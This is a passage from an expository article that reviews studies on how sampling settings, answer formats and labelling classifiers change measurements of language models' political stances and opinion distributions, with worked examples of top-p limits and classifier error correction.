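| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models' sampled answers were closer to people's in all three pairs. The post-trained models produced much more repetitive text, even though the researchers had raised these models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

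Giving all four options the same probability would have scored 0.271, so by this measure the base models were hardly better than random answers. Two other results suggest that they captured more than random variation. They beat the uniform distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons using Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. They also reproduced which groups differ most, but made the differences about 30% too small. The post-trained models made them about twice as large as they really are.

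Models from several families thus give nearly identical answers when asked repeatedly, in both written and numbered replies. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that alignment training can reduce the variance of sampled outputs on ordinary task benchmarks.

The strength of the effect differs between models. Jang and colleagues repeated their artificial tasks on five newer or larger systems. When asked for a 70 to 30 split, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call and Gemini 3 Flash in 99% of calls. GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer in 77%, fairly close to the correct 70%. Its random numbers also varied far more than GPT-4o's, and its most common number, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls. GPT-4o's results on opinion questions may therefore not hold for later OpenAI models.

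### Choosing between Biden and Trump

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o the prompt "Randomly choose: Trump or Biden" 1,000 times, each in a separate conversation, at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.5. At temperature 0, the model chose Biden almost every time. The answers became more mixed as the temperature rose, but the model still chose Biden more than half the time at 1.5.

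A higher temperature could not have removed Biden's lead, because temperature never changes the order of the options. The experiment did not vary top-p.

The prompt asked for a random choice, so the result shows that GPT-4o picks unevenly when asked to choose at random. It does not show that the model supports Biden. Vo and colleagues came closer to asking for a preference in a separate question, which said that the model had been invited to vote in the 2024 presidential election "in a virtual world" and had to choose Trump or Biden. They asked this 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation where the model could see its earlier answers, then repeated the whole procedure to make ten runs. They shuffled the order of the names and used the default temperature of 0.7.

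They define the B-score of an answer $a$ as

$$B(a)=P_{\text{single}}(a)-P_{\text{multi}}(a),$$

where $P_{\text{single}}$ is its share in separate conversations and $P_{\text{multi}}$ its share in the continuing one. When the prompt asked for a random choice, Biden led in separate conversations, but the split was close to even when the model could see its history. When the prompt asked for a vote, the model chose Biden almost every time in both settings, giving a B-score near zero. The researchers take this as a sign of a genuine preference.

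The comparison shows that the model treats the two requests differently. Five earlier "Biden" answers in the conversation are a reason to alternate when the request is for random choices, but not when it is for a vote. But consistency within a conversation is weak evidence of a preference, because a model may repeat its earlier answer. The separate conversations are better evidence of what the model would tell a new user, though even there the prompt ruled out abstaining.

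Answers to most of the other preference questions in the study were less stable. Across all nine topics, including favourite digits and the most livable country, GPT-4o gave its most common answer 89% of the time in separate conversations and 68% of the time in continuing ones.

### Asking the model to state a distribution

A model that gives the same answer every time may still have accurate information about how people differ. A researcher can get that information in one call by asking the model what percentage of people would choose each option. The result is called a stated or verbalised distribution.

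Jang and colleagues had the model state a distribution of answers for each of 100 OpinionQA questions, without personas. The average distance from Pew's human data was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for one sampled answer from each of 100 personas. Basing the personas on people who had actually answered each question didn't help, as the distance was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, they were closer to the human data than the persona answers were, at 0.34 compared with 0.49.

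They don't report what equal percentages for every answer would score on these questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from just spreading the answers out. On Grief-Albert and colleagues' economic questions, where lower scores are better, equal percentages would score 0.271. The larger post-trained Olmo model scored 0.185 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.142, but the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models did no better than equal percentages.

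Ahnert and colleagues also found that stated distributions matched groups of people well, but the advantage was much smaller. They estimated by regression that having the model state a distribution instead of picking one option reduced the distance by 0.07 for the 2016 US presidential vote, 0.05 for the 2017 German election and 0.01 for the 2025 one. They requested a separate distribution for each simulated person, and the US and 2017 German prompts included the person's ideology and party loyalties. These details help predict a vote, so the simulated answers may already have varied realistically between people.

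When a model reports the minority stance as a number in its text, it can write "5%" under greedy decoding or at any value of $p$. The decoding rule then selects the digits of that number rather than one of the opinions.

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 draws, the proportions were almost exactly right, but separate lists put the values in nearly the same order. For a fair coin, the model mostly alternated heads and tails. It was composing a list to fit the requested proportions rather than sampling each value internally. When they asked for a list of one, the model again gave the same answer almost every time.

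A model can give nearly the same distribution every time and still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probabilities that a traveller would choose each of 300 US airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated calls at a temperature of 0.2. But different models gave very different distributions, and Llama models of different sizes named the same top five airports in fewer than 13% of cases. The study didn't include political opinions, where models may have more survey data to draw on, but it is a reason to check stated distributions against human data, or at least against other models, rather than rely on repeated calls to one model.

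### The model's own stance and its estimate of public opinion

Suppose 60% of the public agree with a statement. A model agrees in all 50 of its own answers but, when asked about the public, estimates that 58% of people agree. Its own rate of agreement is 40 percentage points from the public's, while its estimate is off by only 2. The two results are compatible, because a well-informed supporter of any policy could answer the same way.

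The first figure is a failure if the researcher wants the model's answers to represent a population. If the researcher wants to know what the model tells people who ask its opinion, 50 identical answers may be an accurate measurement, and the 58% estimate would be a worse one. A user who asks the question would almost always read "agree", but a report based on the estimate would describe the model as nearly evenly divided.

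Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, confuse a model's own stance with its prediction of human answers. They compared eight models with World Values Survey respondents in 66 countries and regions, using temperature 0 and $p=1$ where the model allowed these settings. They call the percentages each model stated its "opinion distribution", but their prompt told the model to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". GPT-5 had the highest average alignment with the countries, at 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score measures how well it predicted human answers, so a model could achieve it whatever its own stance.

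The country results need the same correction. DeepSeek-R1's percentages were closest to the answers of Americans and furthest from those of Egyptians. This suggests that the model describes something close to American opinion when asked about humans in general, but it doesn't show that the model holds American views.

Jang and colleagues' 57 unvarying pairs don't measure GPT-4o's own stance either, because the prompts told it to answer as someone else. But stable answers are also common without personas, as in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, where the models answered a user directly.

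Before treating identical answers as the model's own stance, a researcher needs to sample without truncation and use a prompt that assigns no persona and allows a refusal or a balanced reply. The answer should also pass checks like those of Ceron and colleagues, who swapped labels and negated statements, because GPT-4o's simulated respondents became much less consistent when the wording and order changed.

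## When the model writes its answer instead of picking an option

Most of the evidence on decoding and political stance comes from answers that are a letter, a number or a short label. The most direct test of $p$ on written text is *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). It varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured how negatively two language models wrote about social groups, but it did not measure political stance.

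### A sweep over p from 2022

The researchers gave GPT-2 small and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo openings such as "The gay person was known for". They generated 100 continuations of each at every setting and kept one sentence from each continuation. A classifier then labeled each sentence for regard, meaning whether it makes the group look good or bad. A second tool scored sentiment from the emotional tone of the words.

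Raising $p$ produced more negative text. For GPT-Neo, the share of sentences with negative regard rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists. The gap between the groups shrank from 23 points to 11 only because the share rose more for Christians.

Top-p would have this effect if the most likely continuations about Christians were favourable and the unfavourable ones were individually rare, because a low $p$ would then remove most of the rare ones. Many of the most likely continuations about atheists were apparently negative already, so a low $p$ kept them. Word counts fit this explanation. As $p$ increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words rose from 0.34% to 1.67% in text about Christians, but only from 2.26% to 2.63% in text about atheists.

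GPT-2 favoured Christians over Muslims at low values of $p$, but this preference reversed above about 0.65. Two researchers who tested the model at different values, say 0.5 and 0.9, could have reported opposite biases. Readers could miss the cause, because three of the ten earlier fairness papers that Dhamala and colleagues list did not report their decoding settings.

These results are a poor guide to current assistants. Both models were small and had no post-training. They were completing sentence fragments, which can continue in many ways, so top-p had many continuations to remove. A post-trained assistant often puts most of its probability on one kind of reply, so the same $p$ may remove very little. Regard also differs from stance, because a text can describe atheists unkindly and still defend their right to hold office.

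No published study appears to have varied $p$ and measured the political stance of current models' written answers. In the closest recent work, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Pandey and Chhetri, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, on more than 2,400 pairs of sentences about Nepali society. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The models rated their agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100 and separately completed open-ended prompts.

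Raising $p$ increased the models' stated agreement with stereotypes but hardly changed the share of their completions that were stereotyped. Across all decoding settings, including several temperatures, the agreement measure ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, while the share of stereotyped completions stayed between 74.0% and 75.5%. So longer text is not always more sensitive to decoding, at least in averages over thousands of prompts.

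*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) deals more directly with politics, but it varied temperature, in five steps from 0.1 to 0.9, rather than $p$. Its prompts also specified which ideology the model should answer from, so the study tests how well a model reproduces a given way of talking, not the stance it takes by default.

### Why written answers leave more room for decoding

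Top-p can remove a stance at any token of a written answer. In the earlier "As, Yes, No" example, it did so at the first token, but the token that determines the stance can also come much later.

Suppose a model starts a balanced five-paragraph reply and has a 10% chance of taking a side at the end of each paragraph. With unrestricted sampling, the reply stays balanced throughout in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of cases. At $p=0.9$, top-p removes the 10% every time, so all the replies stay balanced. Each cut removes only a tenth of the probability at that point, but the five cuts together raise the share of balanced replies by 41 percentage points.

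The limit of $1-p$ for one-token answers can be extended to cover this case. If top-p removes tokens at no more than $m$ positions in any answer, then at temperature 1 it can change the share of any stance by at most

$$1-p^m.$$

This holds because an unrestricted draw has a probability of at least $p$ of landing inside the nucleus at each of those positions. If it lands inside at all of them, truncation makes no difference. For $p=0.95$, the limit is 5 points with one such position and 64 points with twenty. Real effects should usually be much smaller than this limit, because many of the removed tokens are other ways of making the same point.

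Written answers also let the model hedge or decline, so decoding can change how often it takes a side at all.

### Forced choices and written opinions

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues measured how often models hedge when they aren't told to pick an option. They gave ten models the Political Compass statements with the usual four options. Three of the four GPT models and a model called Zephyr never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral, gave a valid answer for 75.8% of the statements.

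The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals, while 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one side. A scoring program that accepts only the four options would discard all of these, including the 22 one-sided answers.

Röttger and colleagues next had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write their opinions, for instance as a blog post. They told the models to take a clear stance and used ten wordings for each format. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 statements under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed with them under most of the open ones. Mistral did the same on 23 statements, and neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement.

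All the answers were generated at temperature zero, so the decoding rule was the same in both formats and can't explain the difference by itself. Near-ties may have added to the number of reversals, but if they were the main cause, some of the 42 should have gone from disagreement to agreement.

The one-sided pattern suggests that the models may simply have agreed more readily with any statement when they saw a list of options. In the sample of 200 written answers that humans labelled, the models disagreed with the statement 158 times. Testing negated statements too, as Ceron and colleagues did, would help separate a general tendency to disagree from a political position.

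Röttger and colleagues also report that the written answers were more right-leaning on economics, with 66.6% of the changes for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral going from left to right. Given the total number of reversals, these percentages must mean 4 of 6 statements and 7 of 10, or 11 of 16 combined. A fair coin tossed 16 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 about one time in five. The evidence for a libertarian shift on social questions is stronger, with 11 of 13 and 9 of 13 changes going in that direction.

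A newer comparison by Debevc and colleagues found the opposite economic shift. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models write an answer to each Political Compass statement before choosing an option, and compared the scores with those read directly from the option probabilities. Ordinary written answers scored 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian on the 20-point scales, though the uncertainty across models was large enough to include no change. When Qwen reasoned at length first, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These estimates are rough because only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly between the two methods.

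Both studies found that the answer format can change the political stance a model reports, but they differ on which way it shifts economic answers. No standard correction converts a multiple-choice score into a written-answer score.

### The first token and the finished answer

One cause of such differences is that the first token may not match the answer that follows. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found such mismatches on up to two thirds of opinion questions, depending on the model. Their prompts ranged from a plain request to select one option to a stricter instruction to begin with a single letter.

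Opinion questions have no correct answers, so they can't show whether to trust the model's written answer or the option with the highest first-token probability. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the written answers generally scored higher. This is indirect evidence for opinions, but it suggests that the first token is sometimes a poor indicator of what the model goes on to write.

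In the answer-then-classify test by Debevc and colleagues, the model first writes a reply. The software then appends a phrase such as "Final answer key:" to the reply and reads the probabilities of the four options at that position. The most likely option matched the stance stated in the last lines of the reply in 95.0% of cases. The rate was 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model, 88.0% for the next smallest and between 90.4% and 99.7% for the others.

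So probabilities can represent a written answer fairly well if the researcher measures them after the model has written it. But the 95.0% figure covers only replies with an unambiguous stance, so it is weak evidence about hedged ones. The method still has no "neither" category, so it spreads a balanced reply over the four options and adds the result to the score.

The option reading at the end involves no randomness, but the written reply before it does. Debevc and colleagues sampled it at the settings that the models' developers recommend:

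| Model | Temperature | p | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 |
| Qwen 3, no reasoning | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Qwen 3, with reasoning | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's average economic score was 0.33 points further left, and its scores were much more consistent across prompts. On the social axis, the typical spread fell to 56% of what it was without reasoning. Temperature, $p$ and the maximum length all changed along with the reasoning mode, so the researchers attribute the difference to the whole procedure. A higher $p$ lets in more tokens, so it probably didn't cause the greater consistency, but the lower temperature may have contributed.

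### Decoding settings in recent audits

Audits of written answers differ a lot in how they generate text. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) produced news articles at temperature 1 and $p=1$. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), which used survey ratings, repeated each prompt 20 times but used different settings for different models. GPT-4 ran at temperature 1 and $p=1$, and Llama 2 ran at temperature 0.7 and $p=0.9$. A difference between those two models' results could come partly from the settings.

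In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 89 political statements in 30 versions each, combining three forms of the statement with ten ways of asking, and collected three answers per version. Three answers are weak evidence of a model's stance on one prompt, because even if all three agree, another stance could still have a probability of 63%. But the 90 answers per statement and model are enough for a reasonable average over wordings.

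In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) combined 60 issues related to the US or China with 100 writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss, in three framings and two languages to make 36,000 prompts. Each of the four models answered every prompt once, at temperature zero. The models generally wrote more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. For example, 30.2% of DeepSeek-V3's Chinese texts on China-related issues were purely positive, compared with 10.9% of its English texts.

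Because the models used greedy decoding, these percentages show the share of prompts that produced each stance, not how often a user would see it. Between 61% and 67% of the English texts about US-related issues were neutral, and sampling might have raised or lowered that figure. The main finding about language covers many issues and four models, so it probably doesn't depend on prompts where two stances were almost equally likely.

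The templates are another source of error. Lim and Röttger took their templates from IssueBench, a collection of writing requests derived from real conversations. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared prompts made from such templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples. For the same model, topic and user stance, the two kinds of prompt produced systematically different estimates of the model's stance, most visibly when the user was meant to be neutral. In that case, the templates exaggerated the model's leaning in the direction of the phrase inserted into them. Human judges also found the template prompts less realistic, ranking them first in 24.7% of comparisons, against 36.1% for the model-written prompts and 39.2% for real ones.

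The best-known recent test used far fewer answers. In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of left-only answers was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93%. Hindi (2026) describes the same contrast between ChatGPT and Gemini in a University of Michigan article, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

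The Decoder doesn't report the decoding settings or the number of answers per question, though the Post published its code. Every percentage matches a whole number of answers out of 30, after rounding, which would be consistent with 30 questions and one recorded answer each. If so, Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

How much the totals would change in a second run depends on how consistent each chatbot is. If GPT-5.5 had an 80% chance of giving a left-only answer to every question, its total would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If it always gave a left-only answer to 24 questions and never to the other six, its total would never change. We can't tell these cases apart with only one answer per question. In either case, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the chatbots in the middle is uncertain.

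### When the classifier is wrong

Someone or something has to label each written answer, and labelling errors don't cancel out as the number of draws grows. Let $q$ be the true share of answers in favour of a statement, $a$ the probability that the classifier recognises such an answer, and $b$ the probability that it wrongly labels any other answer as being in favour. The expected share after labelling is

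$$q_{\text{obs}}=a\,q+b\,(1-q).$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, the results are:

| True share in favour | Expected share after labelling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

Labelling errors pull the shares towards the middle, so a model with a clear stance looks more divided than it is. The relative error is largest for rare stances. In the first row, nearly 10 of the 14 points come from mislabelled answers.

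More draws only make the wrong figure look more certain. If the true share is 20%, then 400 answers give an interval of roughly 22% to 30%, and 10,000 answers give one of 25% to 27%. Neither contains the true value. A researcher who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct the estimate with

$$\hat q=\frac{q_{\text{obs}}-b}{a-b}.$$

Here the correction gives $(0.26-0.10)/0.80=20\%$. It also divides the sampling error by $a-b$, so the margin of error for 400 answers grows from 4.3 to 5.4 points.

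Researchers have to estimate $a$ and $b$ by comparing the classifier with human labels, which adds uncertainty. If they check 100 answers in favour and 100 others, the margin in this example rises to about 8 points, mostly because of the uncertainty in $b$. Labelling more answers by hand would then help more than generating new ones.

The same errors make any decoding effect look smaller. A change in $p$ that lowers the true share by 10 points lowers the observed share by only 8, so detecting it takes about one and a half times as many draws.

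A classifier with high overall accuracy can still be unreliable on one category. GPT-4's labels were almost perfect on the 200 answers that Röttger and colleagues checked by hand, but only 10 of those were in the "neither" category. Even if GPT-4 got all 10 right, its true error rate on such answers could be as high as 26%. Current assistants often hedge, so a classifier needs much more testing on this category.

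Finer categories are harder to label. Lim and Röttger used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort texts into six categories, five degrees of support and a refusal. Its F1 score, averaged over the six categories, was 0.813. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect. The human annotators also disagreed on some texts. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance. Some of the classifier's errors are therefore probably on texts that people would also label differently.

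A classifier's error rate can also differ between topics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) used GPT-5.4 mini to label the political stance of training documents. The share of correct labels ranged from 85% for environmental protection to 69% for law and order. If a classifier of model answers varied as much, a model could seem to hold firmer views on one issue than on another only because the classifier labeled answers on that issue more reliably.

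Faulborn and colleagues dropped every answer on which their classifier was less than 90% confident. This raised the F1 score of the remaining labels to 0.93 but removed about a third of the data. Such a filter can distort the results if it removes some kinds of answer more often than others. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are in favour, 20 against and 40 neutral, and the classifier is confident enough about 80% of the answers that take a side but only 45% of the neutral ones. The filter then keeps 32, 16 and 18 respectively, so the neutral share falls from 40% to 27% and the model looks more opinionated than it was in the full set of answers.

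Comparing decoding settings is also harder because high values of $p$ and temperature can make text less coherent, and a classifier may handle incoherent text differently. Dhamala and colleagues tested this by shuffling words in 1,489 good sentences. Shuffling half the words lowered the share that the classifier marked as negative regard from 23.9% to 21.7%. They had found the opposite change at high $p$, where more text was negative, so this kind of error can't explain their result. It could still create or hide a small effect in a study of political stance, unless its researchers check the classifier against human labels at each setting.
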